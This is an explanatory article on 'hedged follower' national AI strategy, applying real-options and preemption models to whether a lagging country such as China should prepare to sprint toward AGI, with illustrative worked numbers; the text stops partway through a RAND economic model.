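# Hedged follower strategies: staying near the AI frontier while keeping the option to sprint toward AGI

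## What a hedged follower strategy is

A hedged follower strategy is a policy for a country that is behind in artificial intelligence (AI) and unsure how much that will matter. The country stays a few months behind the leader, which costs far less than leading, and spends extra to keep the ability to race later. It races only if it sees good evidence that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a permanent lead. China is the usual example, though analysts disagree about whether it follows such a policy.

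### Terms

AGI is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary widely. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a two-decade-old survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence from the technical literature. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in September 2025, say the term most commonly means the point where AI matches or outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever gets there first. The quoted clause adds a disputed prediction to the definition. Hedged followers doubt that prediction, so the capability and its consequences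 need separate names.

Because the term "AGI" is vague, officials who plan to race once it looks near could spend months arguing over whether that point has come. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely accepted their account of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence.

The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Frontier lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that China lagged the United States by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14. Epoch compares public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down,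 what happens to Chinese AI?*, from late 2026, adds about two months to the American lead. The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, gives an estimate of up to nine months as American officials close off access to rented chips and American labs make their models harder to copy.

A follower that lags by seven months may need longer than seven months to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, fewer of those ideas are left to pick up, so the follower has to rely more on its own, slower research. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, even with the leader standing still. Gan took both figures from an earlier scenario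 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions, not measurements. The mechanism is plausible for any follower that relies heavily on the leader.

A decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer challenge the leader. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a technology that would be enough for "complete world domination". The China analyst Dan Wang recounts this in a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang mentions that AI might give its owner such an advantage through cyber capabilities that cripple an enemy's command systems, or by improving itself until rivals could not catch up with the owner's science. A lead of a few months on benchmarks is far from either outcome.

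A sprint is a rapid, costly concentration of a country's AI resources on reaching AGI. Latent capacity means the resources a government could use for a sprint but currently doesn't, such as chips that serve chatbot customers, engineers in other industries, or spare electricity. Every large economy has some latent capacity by accident, but a hedging government pays to make it usable at short notice.

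### Three views of AI, and advice to the leader

How much a country should spend on AGI depends on which view of the technology is right. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Joseph Webster (2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters believe that AGI is close and that the first country to get it will hold a lasting, probably permanent advantage. Webster places Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI in this camp. Marathoners expect AI to change industries unevenly, one at a time, and don't expect AGI by 2030, or possibly ever. Webster considers them the dominant camp among experts in both the United States and China. Skeptics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think AGI is decades away if it comes at all, and see echoes of the dot-com bubble.

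In August 2025, Webster advised the United States, which leads, to "Expect a Long Run, Be Ready For a Sprint". He judged AGI unlikely in the near term and recommended that Washington plan as the marathoners would while staying able to change course. One preparation he mentions is the groundwork for a huge, government-scale data-center campus aimed at AGI. Anyone who thinks AGI is unlikely soon but cannot rule it out has a reason to make some preparations, so the case for a hedge does not depend on being Chinese or even on being behind.

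Hedging is riskier for a follower than for a leader. A leader that waits too long still starts its sprint ahead, whereas a follower starts behind, possibly against a leader that is already sprinting.

### Four postures

The sprinters' beliefs lead to a policy of racing now. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas spread among American officials after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the resulting strategy as maximum acceleration combined with maximum denial of chips and technology to Beijing, and questions its premises.

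A government that races to AGI has less money for everything else. Webster thinks a consistent sprinter might have to cut back or scrap America's next fighter aircraft or its next attack submarine. If AGI then failed to arrive, the country would have lost hundreds of billions of dollars while China cemented its industrial dominance. Racing also invites attack. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), AI developers cannot currently stop a state from stealing their models, and a government that expects a rival's AI to put it at the rival's mercy has reason to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centers.

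Plain following means copying what works and selling it cheaply, with no plan to race at any point. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces a thread in which the essayist Gwern attributes this attitude to China, which would let the Americans pay for the discoveries and then deploy the results at scale for less, as the Chinese carmaker BYD did to Tesla. This is the cheapest way to stay near the frontier and the right policy if AGI never becomes decisive. Gwern also imagines the other case, in which the United States publicly demonstrates an AGI and Xi Jinping realizes how badly he has misjudged, declares a national emergency and begins a race he had not prepared for, about a year behind.

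A hedged follower prepares in advance for the possibility that it will need to sprint toward AGI. From outside it looks much like a plain follower, with similar models, a similar lag and similar talk about putting AI to use in the economy. But it also spends money on sites with power connections, more domestic chip production than ordinary demand would justify, and officials assigned to watch the leader. The follower pays for these every year and may never need them. It may also prepare for the wrong kind of race, or recognize too late that it needs to sprint. Rivals may mistake its preparations for the start of a sprint.

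Abstaining means staying out of frontier development, alone or under an agreement. The abstainer gives up any benefits of the most capable systems and runs the risk that others keep developing them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Racing improves a country's odds of winning, but the model assumes that a country that wins by racing avoids catastrophe only 85 percent of the time. A country that loses a safe race forfeits only the winner's advantage, so abstaining looks better when that advantage is smaller.

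Abstaining and hedging can overlap. In Gan's model, an agreement to pause holds only while each side could detect a secret advance by the other and restart in time to respond. Two countries that paused on those terms would both be keeping capacity in reserve, as a hedged follower does.

### Readiness as an option

In economics, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later, when more is known. For example, someone who buys a plot at the edge of a town can wait to see whether the town grows in that direction before building on it. The owner pays taxes and interest each year while waiting. If the town grows that way, the owner builds. If it does not, the owner has lost the taxes and interest but has avoided paying for flats that nobody wants. Waiting is also risky, because a neighbor may build first and take the tenants.

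The hedged follower's readiness to sprint corresponds to the plot of land. The holding cost is what it spends each year to stay ready, and it exercises the option by starting the sprint. The trigger is the evidence that would lead it to start. The neighbor who builds first corresponds to preemption, a rival's move that removes the value of waiting before the follower has acted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies real options mathematics to the AGI race and identifies conditions under which competitors race even though each expects to be worse off for it, because the prize goes almost entirely to the winner.

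One important difference is that the landowner can see the town growing, while a follower cannot see models that the leader's companies have built and kept private.

### What the strategy needs

A hedged follower strategy works only if keeping the option to sprint is cheap, the evidence for sprinting arrives in time, and a sprint started at that point can still succeed.

Following is currently cheap. ChinaTalk's article compares Chinese labs to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because they can use techniques, datasets and model outputs that American companies have already paid for. It estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. But preparing to sprint requires separate spending. Webster treats the marathoner approach as a "natural hedge" that lets a country scale its efforts up or down. But he also says that marathoners would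 build smaller data centers close to users to run finished models, while sprinters need massive campuses to train new ones. Only some of the marathoner's investment would carry over to a sprint, and Webster's advice does not account for the cost of the rest.

The evidence has to arrive while a sprint can still succeed. The time between the first usable evidence and the point after which a sprint would fail may be called the response window. Webster warns that AI has "inherent recognition and observability lags". If the first clear sign of AGI is a public demonstration, the follower has already lost the months when the leader kept the system to itself.

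Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much computing power (compute) helps a follower succeed. The follower that needed 12 months to catch a halted leader would need 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. China is far from that position, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A real leader would also probably keep advancing.

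The value of hedging depends on how quickly a lead in AGI becomes irreversible. Wang doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb, unless the advantage proved decisive at once. If he is right and a close follower can arrive late without being shut out, plain following does nearly as well as hedging, and the extra readiness adds little. If the advantage is immediate, the sprint starts too late, and only racing from the beginning would have helped. Hedging is worthwhile in the cases between, where being first matters a great deal but takes months or years to become permanent.

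In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks American advocates of racing what the winner would do with the same interval, a year of sole possession. If the winner spent the year on rapid economic growth, a prepared follower could still catch up. If it used the year to disable rival programs by hacking or air strikes, the follower probably could not. Gwern suspects that the advocates have not decided.

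### Why China is the main case

China is close behind the leader, draws much of its progress from the leader's work, and has a government that can direct industry on a large scale. Its companies also behave as a follower's would. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes them as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because government policy steers them there and partly because American export controls leave them short of chips. This behavior is consistent with a plain follower, a hedged follower, or a country that wants to race but can't get the hardware.

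Observers disagree about the intentions behind this behavior. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that China does not appear to be racing toward AGI and see no sign of a Manhattan-type project. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that pursuing AGI is already a top priority of the Party's technology planning, alongside wide adoption. Gwern based his picture of China as a relaxed follower on remarks the physicist Steve Hsu made during a trip there, but Hsu later clarified that Chinese government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier.

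## What the option to sprint is worth

A government choosing whether to race, hedge or abstain has to compare a large bill now with a small bill now and possibly a large one later. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- p, the chance that AGI proves decisive;
- L, the loss a country avoids by staying in contention if AGI is decisive;
- r and C, the chance of success and the cost of a sprint that starts now;
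- s and K, the chance of success and the cost of a sprint that starts later, once the evidence is in;
- h, the holding cost, added up over the whole wait.

Set the value of abstaining at zero. An abstainer still faces an expected loss of p·L, so zero is only a baseline, and the other two values show how far each posture improves on it:

Racing now = p·r·L − C

Hedging = −h + p·max(0, s·L − K)

A racing country pays C whatever happens and benefits only if AGI is decisive and its sprint succeeds. A hedging country always pays h, and loses nothing more if AGI turns out not to be decisive, because it never sprints. If AGI is decisive, the hedging country sprints only if the expected benefit of a late sprint, s·L, exceeds the cost, K. The "max" in the formula represents this option not to sprint.

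The formula is simple because it assumes the follower learns for certain, during the wait, whether AGI is decisive. Missed signals and false alarms would lower the value of hedging, and a rival who acts first would lower s. The formula also treats a loss of 200 as twice as bad as a loss of 100, which a government that fears for its survival might dispute.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Let p be 0.2 and L be 200, in billions of dollars or any other unit. A sprint now succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 30. Holding the option costs 5, and a late sprint succeeds with probability 0.5 and costs 35. Then:

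- racing now is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 200 − 30 = 2;
- hedging is worth −5 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 200 − 35) = 8.

Hedging has a higher expected net benefit, even though the late sprint costs more and is much more likely to fail. Waiting cuts the expected benefit from 32 to 20, but it also cuts expected spending from 30 to 12, because the follower never pays for a sprint in four out of five cases.

The ranking changes with p:

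| Chance that AGI is decisive | Racing now | Hedging | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −22 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 34 | 21 | 0 |

Hedging is the best strategy when p is between about 0.08 and 0.26. Webster's sprinters would put p well above that range and a firm skeptic would put it near zero, so neither has much reason to hedge.

The late sprint's chance of success, s, matters more than its cost. At p = 0.2, hedging is worse than racing once s falls below 0.35, and worse than abstaining below 0.30. The sprint's cost could rise from 35 to 65 before racing did as well as hedging, because the follower pays it only one time in five. A hedging government should therefore give the ability to move quickly priority over reducing the sprint's cost.

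Holding costs grow with time. If the holding cost were 5 per year instead of 5 in total, the hedge would be worth 3 with a two-year wait and −2 with a three-year wait, ignoring interest.

A plain follower, who pays nothing to prepare, might still improvise a sprint once the evidence came in. If an improvised sprint also cost 35 but succeeded only a quarter of the time, plain following would be worth 0.2 × (0.25 × 200 − 35) = 3, and preparation would be worthwhile. If improvisation worked 40 percent of the time, plain following would be worth 9, more than the hedge. Preparation is therefore worthwhile only if it makes a late sprint substantially more promising than an improvised one.

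The same condition appears in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait. The pilot earns nothing directly but builds skills that make later deployment more profitable. It beats waiting only when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and the paper's numbers are also illustrative, but the condition follows from the arithmetic whatever the numbers are.

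### Why uncertainty favors waiting

In this example, racing now passes the usual test for an investment because its expected benefit of 32 exceeds its cost of 30. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains why that test fails for an irreversible project that can wait. In one of its examples, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds.

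At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The owner gives up a year of sales but never gets stuck with a factory making $50 widgets. The difference of $86 is the value of being able to decide later. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost year of sales would outweigh the protection, and the owner should build at once.

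Waiting protects against the bad outcomes while keeping the good ones, so it becomes more valuable as the outcomes spread further apart. The AGI example shows the same effect when the expected stake, p·L, stays at 40 but the probability and the size of the stake change. With a 40 percent chance that AGI puts 100 at stake, racing is worth 2 and hedging is worth 1. With a 10 percent chance that it puts 400 at stake, racing is still worth 2, but hedging is worth 11.5. Racing's value doesn't change because the racer pays the full cost in every case, so only the expected stake matters. Hedging's value rises because the hedger pays for the sprint only in the cases that justify it.

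Uncertainty can therefore raise spending on readiness while lowering spending on the project itself. Pindyck gives the example of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but also became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill later, while they cut development and produced less oil.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

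In practice the uncertainty rarely clears up on a known date. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest in a project whose value keeps changing unpredictably. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, built a broader theory of investment on the same idea, that waiting brings better but never complete information.

Let V be the present value of the completed project and I the cost of building it, which the investor cannot recover. V changes at random from year to year, with volatility σ. The discount rate is ρ. The payout rate, δ, is what a finished project yields each year as a share of its value, and so what an investor gives up by waiting. The rule is to invest once V reaches

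V* = β/(β − 1) × I

where

β = ½ − (ρ − δ)/σ² + √[((ρ − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2ρ/σ²].

The first equation comes from two conditions. While the investor waits, the option is worth A·V^β for some constant A. At the threshold V*, this must equal the payoff from investing, V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate as V increases at that point, or the investor could do better by choosing a slightly different threshold. Matching the rates gives β·A·V*^(β−1) = 1, so the option is worth V*/β. Setting this equal to V* − I and solving for V* gives the rule.

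With the discount rate and payout rate both at 4 percent and volatility at 20 percent, β is 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If volatility is 40 percent, β falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times cost. A higher payout rate lowers the threshold because the investor gives up more by waiting. With a payout rate of 8 percent and volatility of 20 percent, the threshold is about 1.4 times cost.

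McDonald and Siegel (1982), in the working-paper version, put the volatility of the stock market at about 20 percent. Expectations about AGI have probably been more volatile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. In the second, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the first.

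Racing now offers benefits of 32 for a cost of 30, which is far below either threshold. Once the follower knows that AGI is decisive, a late sprint offers an expected benefit of 100 for a cost of 35, or about 2.9 times its cost. That is above the threshold at 20 percent volatility but below it at 40 percent. Under the simple formula, the follower would sprint at once because nothing remains to learn. If the evidence stayed unclear, the same follower could still be better off waiting under the continuous-time rule.

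The basic rule assumes the opportunity never expires, so it would be bad advice for a country whose window to respond is closing. McDonald and Siegel also solved a version in which the opportunity can vanish without warning. In that version, if volatility is 40 percent and the project's expected growth stays at zero, a 10 percent chance each year of losing the opportunity lowers the threshold from about 3.7 to 2.1.

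### Preparing in stages

A government can pay for its readiness in stages. Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977, and *Real Options Analysis* gives multi-stage research and development as a typical application. *Sequential Investment Options*, a textbook chapter, describes projects that need a series of "mini-investments" to keep the final opportunity open. The investor cannot recover these outlays, but each one buys the right to make the next. A hedged follower might first pay for land, permits and a team to watch the leader, then for power connections and chips, and only then for a sprint.

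We can value such a sequence by working backward from the last decision. Suppose the follower in the example can split its holding cost, paying 1 now and 4 later. There is a 40 percent chance of an early sign that AGI may be decisive. If the sign appears, the chance that AGI is decisive rises to 50 percent; otherwise it falls to zero. The overall chance is still 20 percent.

A late sprint is worth 65 when AGI is decisive. Once the early sign has appeared, paying 4 for a 50 percent chance of 65 is worth a net 28.5. At the start, paying 1 for a 40 percent chance of that 28.5 is worth a net 10.4, compared with 8 for paying all 5 up front. The extra 2.4 comes from saving the second payment of 4 in 60 percent of cases.

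However, if postponing the second payment lowered the sprint's chance of success from 0.5 to below 0.44, the loss would exceed the gain from waiting. It is therefore unwise to postpone a permit or grid connection that takes years to arrange, even if most of the chips can wait. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) makes a similar point about companies, which cannot always react to new information as it arrives because what they can do later depends on what they built earlier.

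Preparing in stages also makes it easier to delay. Majd and Pindyck (1987) find in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* that uncertainty reduces spending more when an investor can reconsider a program as it proceeds. A government that reviewed its preparations at every stage might postpone the expensive later stages whenever the outlook became less clear.

The opposite failure is a program that never stops. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that a series of investments is not an option just because it is made in steps. An investor needs a clear point at which to give up, and that point is harder to identify when the work keeps creating new possibilities. A reserve data center could easily become hard to close. Once ministries use it and a province depends on its jobs, officials will have reasons unrelated to AGI to keep paying for it. Tewari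 warns that a corporate pilot without a rule for moving to deployment can turn into a recurring cost. A government can reduce this risk by deciding, before each stage, what evidence would justify the next one and what would end the program.

### How well the theory fits a state

Governments face irreversible choices too. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 paper opens with a government deciding whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Because the government can delay the canal but cannot reverse its ecological damage, the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before construction starts.

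A sprint is less final than that, because the data centers can still serve ordinary customers if AGI disappoints. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that being able to sell off capacity later generally increases the incentive to invest now, while being able to expand later reduces it. In the worked example, a racing country that could recover 7.5 of its 30 whenever AGI proved not to be decisive would do as well as the hedger. Recovering a quarter of the cost seems plausible for buildings and power lines, but less so for chips, which newer models soon outperform. The hedger could also reuse some of its preparations, but it has spent much less, so it has less to recover.

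The option is harder to price. The mathematics comes from stock options, where an investor can reproduce the option's returns by trading the stock, so market prices determine the option's value. Pindyck notes that this requires a traded asset, or a mix of them, that moves in step with the project's value. Shares in AI companies track expected profits, but no asset tracks what a country would lose if a rival gained a decisive advantage. Analysts can still calculate a threshold without such an asset, but Pindyck says they then have no theory for choosing the correct discount rate unless they make restrictive assumptions about preferences. With 40 percent volatility and no expected growth, raising the discount rate from 2 to 8 percent lowers the threshold from 5.8 to 2.6 times cost.

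The odds are no easier to estimate. In the survey that forecast machines outperforming humans at every task in 2047, the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than optimize around a single estimate. They also point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance is little help in judging whether a given policy would change that chance. The formula requires r and s, the chances that two different policies would succeed, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't provide them.

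A government that cannot settle on p can compare how far each posture might fall short of the best choice. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4. Using the values in the table, racing could fall short by as much as 22, abstaining by as much as 34, and hedging by at most 13. This is a better argument for hedging than the 8 in the worked example, because it doesn't require officials to agree on the odds. But it still depends on the late sprint. If s were 0.3, hedging could fall short by 29, and racing would be the safer choice.

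Officials may also disagree about the stakes. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who accept the same forecast can reach different decisions because they have different values and constraints. Suppose everyone in a government accepts p = 0.2, but the military puts L at 400 and the finance ministry puts it at 100. The military would race, because it values racing at 34 and hedging at 28. The finance ministry would abstain, because it values abstaining at zero, hedging at −2 and racing at −14. Hedging is the second choice of both, so the government could hedge as a compromise even though no one in it thinks hedging is best. The compromise would be fragile, since each side would want to change it at the next budget.

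The most serious problem arises if waiting teaches the follower nothing. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* notes that information often comes from a firm's own investments rather than from watching the market. If only a full-scale effort could show whether AGI is decisive, the follower would still put p at 0.2 after waiting. A late sprint would then cost 35 for an expected benefit of 20, so the follower would decline it and would have spent the holding cost of 5 for nothing.

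A follower has one advantage over most investors, because it may be able to learn whether a full-scale effort works by watching the leader try one. But the leader may keep the results private, and if it is also hedging, it may not make the effort at all. Even when the leader does sprint and the follower can see the results, the leader is already pulling ahead, so the follower's chance of success falls while it learns whether to start.

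## How a rival's progress can end the option

A rival could gain a decisive advantage while the follower is still waiting, and a sprint started after that would fail. The calculations so far leave out this risk, because they assume that the follower can wait as long as it likes and would lose only money and benefits by waiting.

### A yearly risk of losing the option

The simplest correction is to add a yearly chance, λ, that a rival ends the option, as McDonald and Siegel do for an opportunity that can vanish. In the formula for β, the last term under the square root changes from 2ρ/σ² to 2(ρ + λ)/σ², because a future payoff is now discounted for the chance that it never comes as well as for the delay.

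With the discount and payout rates both at 4 percent and volatility at 20 percent, increasing λ from 0 to 20 percent raises β from 2 to 4 and lowers the threshold for acting from twice the cost to about 1.33 times the cost.

| Yearly chance of foreclosure, λ | Threshold for acting (multiple of cost) | Value of the option when a sprint is worth exactly its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 25% of the cost |
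| 10% | 1.46 | 14% |
| 20% | 1.33 | 11% |
| 50% | 1.21 | 7% |

The last column shows the option's value to a follower that would only break even by sprinting today. A λ of 20 percent cuts that value by more than half. A follower with a fast-moving rival therefore has reason to sprint on weaker evidence and to spend less on staying ready.

The same risk changes the worked example, in which hedging was worth 8 and racing now was worth 2. If λ is 20 percent, the option has about a 55 percent chance of surviving three years. If the total holding cost stays at 5, hedging is worth more than racing now only if the wait is shorter than about three years, and more than abstaining only if the wait is shorter than about five.

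Those figures assume that the follower can tell when it has lost the option and so avoids a pointless sprint. If it can't tell, it sprints anyway whenever AGI proves decisive, and hedging becomes worse than racing after less than two years.

A rival chooses when to move, and its choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. A constant λ omits this dependence and so models foreclosure as an accident, like a flood.

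### Moving early to avoid being second

In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analyzed this kind of preemption among firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. As *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* summarizes the early work on such races, fear of being second makes competitors move sooner than they would like, until going first is worth no more than going second.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 to the first country that builds it, and the second country ends up with 20 after its own costs. Building it costs 140 today, and the cost falls by 10 a year until it reaches 40 in year ten. Ignoring interest, a country with no rival would wait until year ten and earn 60.

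With an equally capable rival, waiting until year ten is unsafe. Each country would rather build slightly earlier and earn almost 60 than come second and earn 20. But each knows the other is thinking the same way, so each plans to build earlier still. This stops in year six, when the cost is 80 and the first country earns 20, the same as the second. Competition has eliminated the entire gain from waiting. If the second country got nothing, the race would begin in year four and the winner would earn nothing either.

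The outcome is different when one country is behind. Suppose building always costs the follower 30 more than the leader. The follower would not want to build first until year nine, so the leader can wait until just before then and earn about 50. If the follower cuts its disadvantage from 30 to 10, the leader has to build just before year seven. So if the leader sees the follower preparing to sprint, the preparations can lead it to build sooner, which is what the follower fears.

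### Waiting to avoid starting a race

Helen Weeds (2002) found that competition can delay research when a project's value is uncertain and it may fail. Two rivals who could each start such a project may both hold back because each fears that starting would set off a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recounts her comparison with marathon runners, who pace one another and put off the sprint.

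Suppose a prize will turn out next year to be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal odds. Two equal countries can each pay 20 to compete for it. If one starts now, the other follows at once and each has an even chance of winning, so starting now is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. If both wait, they compete only if the prize proves valuable, in which case each expects to gain 100 − 20 = 80. The chance of that is one half, so waiting is worth 40 to each, 10 more than starting now.

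The two countries can both hold back only while each can respond to the other's sprint quickly enough that starting first adds little to the chance of winning. If starting first raised a country's chance of winning above 60 percent, the country would earn more than 40 by starting now, so it would stop waiting.

That condition is hard for an AI follower to meet, because the follower starts behind and the leader can work in secret for months. The waiting that Weeds describes is most plausible when AGI still looks distant and neither side expects a few months' head start to make much difference.

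### Shared catastrophe

Recent models of the AI race add the possibility that AGI harms everyone, including a country that did not build it. One might expect this danger to hold countries back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* it does not, for a reason that is easiest to see in the payoffs. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage if it isn't, and S the second country's share of the value. Then:

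Going first = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Going second = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The expected damage, (1 − π)·D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. The country prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)·π), but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)·D)/((1 − S)·π). The paper calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where each country deploys AGI even though it expects to lose.

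For example, let I be 30, π be 0.8, D be 200 and S be zero. A country then prefers to go first once AGI is worth 37.5, although deployment is not worthwhile until AGI is worth 87.5. Doubling the damage D raises the second threshold to 137.5 and leaves the first unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

The result depends heavily on how much of AGI's value the loser gets. If the loser gets a quarter, the value at which countries race doubles to 75. The result also depends on how safe each country thinks its rival's AGI would be. If a country believes its own AGI would be safe 80 percent of the time and its rival's 70 percent, it prefers to go first once AGI is worth just 12.5.

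The paper uses the language of real options, and V moves at random, as in an options model. But neither threshold contains V's growth rate or volatility, because each comes from comparing payoffs at a single moment. The author acknowledges this and leaves the value of waiting to future research. The model therefore describes a country that expects its rival to deploy AGI at any moment. A hedged follower cannot use it to decide how long to wait before that point.

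The cancellation also assumes that the danger is the same whichever country deploys AGI. If one country's restraint meant that nobody deployed it, holding back would be worth zero, and the full expected damage would count against going first.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, a worse catastrophe gives countries more reason to pause, because a country that pauses to work on safety can still win, and win safely. The model covers one decision, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. When two countries are level and the winner takes everything, a country whose rival is racing should pause only if losing control would be more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is pausing, the threshold falls to about 1.6 times.

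Followers are harder to restrain than leaders because they have more to gain from the extra speed that comes with neglecting safety. In the same model, a follower with a 27 percent chance of winning if both countries pause keeps its side of the pause only if losing control would be at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader keeps its side if that ratio is at least 0.4.

The paper also concludes that certainty about whether superintelligence can be built encourages racing. If so, the evidence that a hedged follower is waiting for would also push its rival to race. But the paper's equations measure uncertainty as the amount of luck in who wins, and doubling that amount lowers the figure of 8.9 to about 2.2. One country always wins in the model, whereas a government that doubted superintelligence was possible would expect no winner. The model therefore shows that countries race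 more readily when a small gain in speed reliably decides the outcome.

### Knowing whether the rival has stopped

In the two models above, neither side watches the other over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze two firms that both advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop. They suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

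If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it wrongly believed, at every moment, that its rival was about to stop. In one of their examples, firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0 when profits do not depend on who is ahead, and somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 when profits depend moderately on who is ahead.

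Slow information makes matters worse. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps advancing. If the rival finds out too slowly, stopping first is never worthwhile, and the firms may race until a disaster occurs. Distrust has a similar effect. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

*Racing to Ruin* models stopping as permanent, which leaves no room for hedging. A hedged follower holds back but can start again, so even a leader that saw it hold back could not treat the decision as final. The follower would therefore find it harder to give the assurance that lets two firms stop in the model.

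### When the leader restrains itself

Gan considers the opposite case, in which the leader slows or stops while a follower six months behind keeps going at full speed. In his calibration, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research moves only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would at full speed.

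A leader can therefore slow down a great deal without being caught. At full speed, it puts half its computing power into making its models more capable. Gan finds that it would stay ahead indefinitely even if that share fell to 0.86 percent, provided both sides' computing power keeps growing at the same rate. If the share fell to 0.5 percent and a quarter of the leader's computing power went to safety, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

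A follower that overtakes the leader may still lose the race. In one scenario, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing and passes it. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slower research. It benefits from its temporary lead only if it can act on it at once, for instance against the leader's military or AI program.

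These numbers depend on the assumed 12-month catch-up time. A follower with better researchers of its own would be a greater threat.

### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

All these models assume a prize for coming first. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks how an early lead in AGI could grow into lasting economic dominance. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which the leader's gains are self-reinforcing, so that no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The claim is about income and productivity, and Sytsma stresses that it does not show whether the leader could coerce anyone.

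The model follows two economies in which AGI can do any work that people can. It tracks the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their technology (T), how widely they use AI (U), their AI hardware (H) and their income per person (Y). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the two are equal. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as neither side's use of AI is short of hardware, the yearly changes are:

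- technology: −f·T + b·U
- use: c·T − d·U
- hardware: m·Y − e·H

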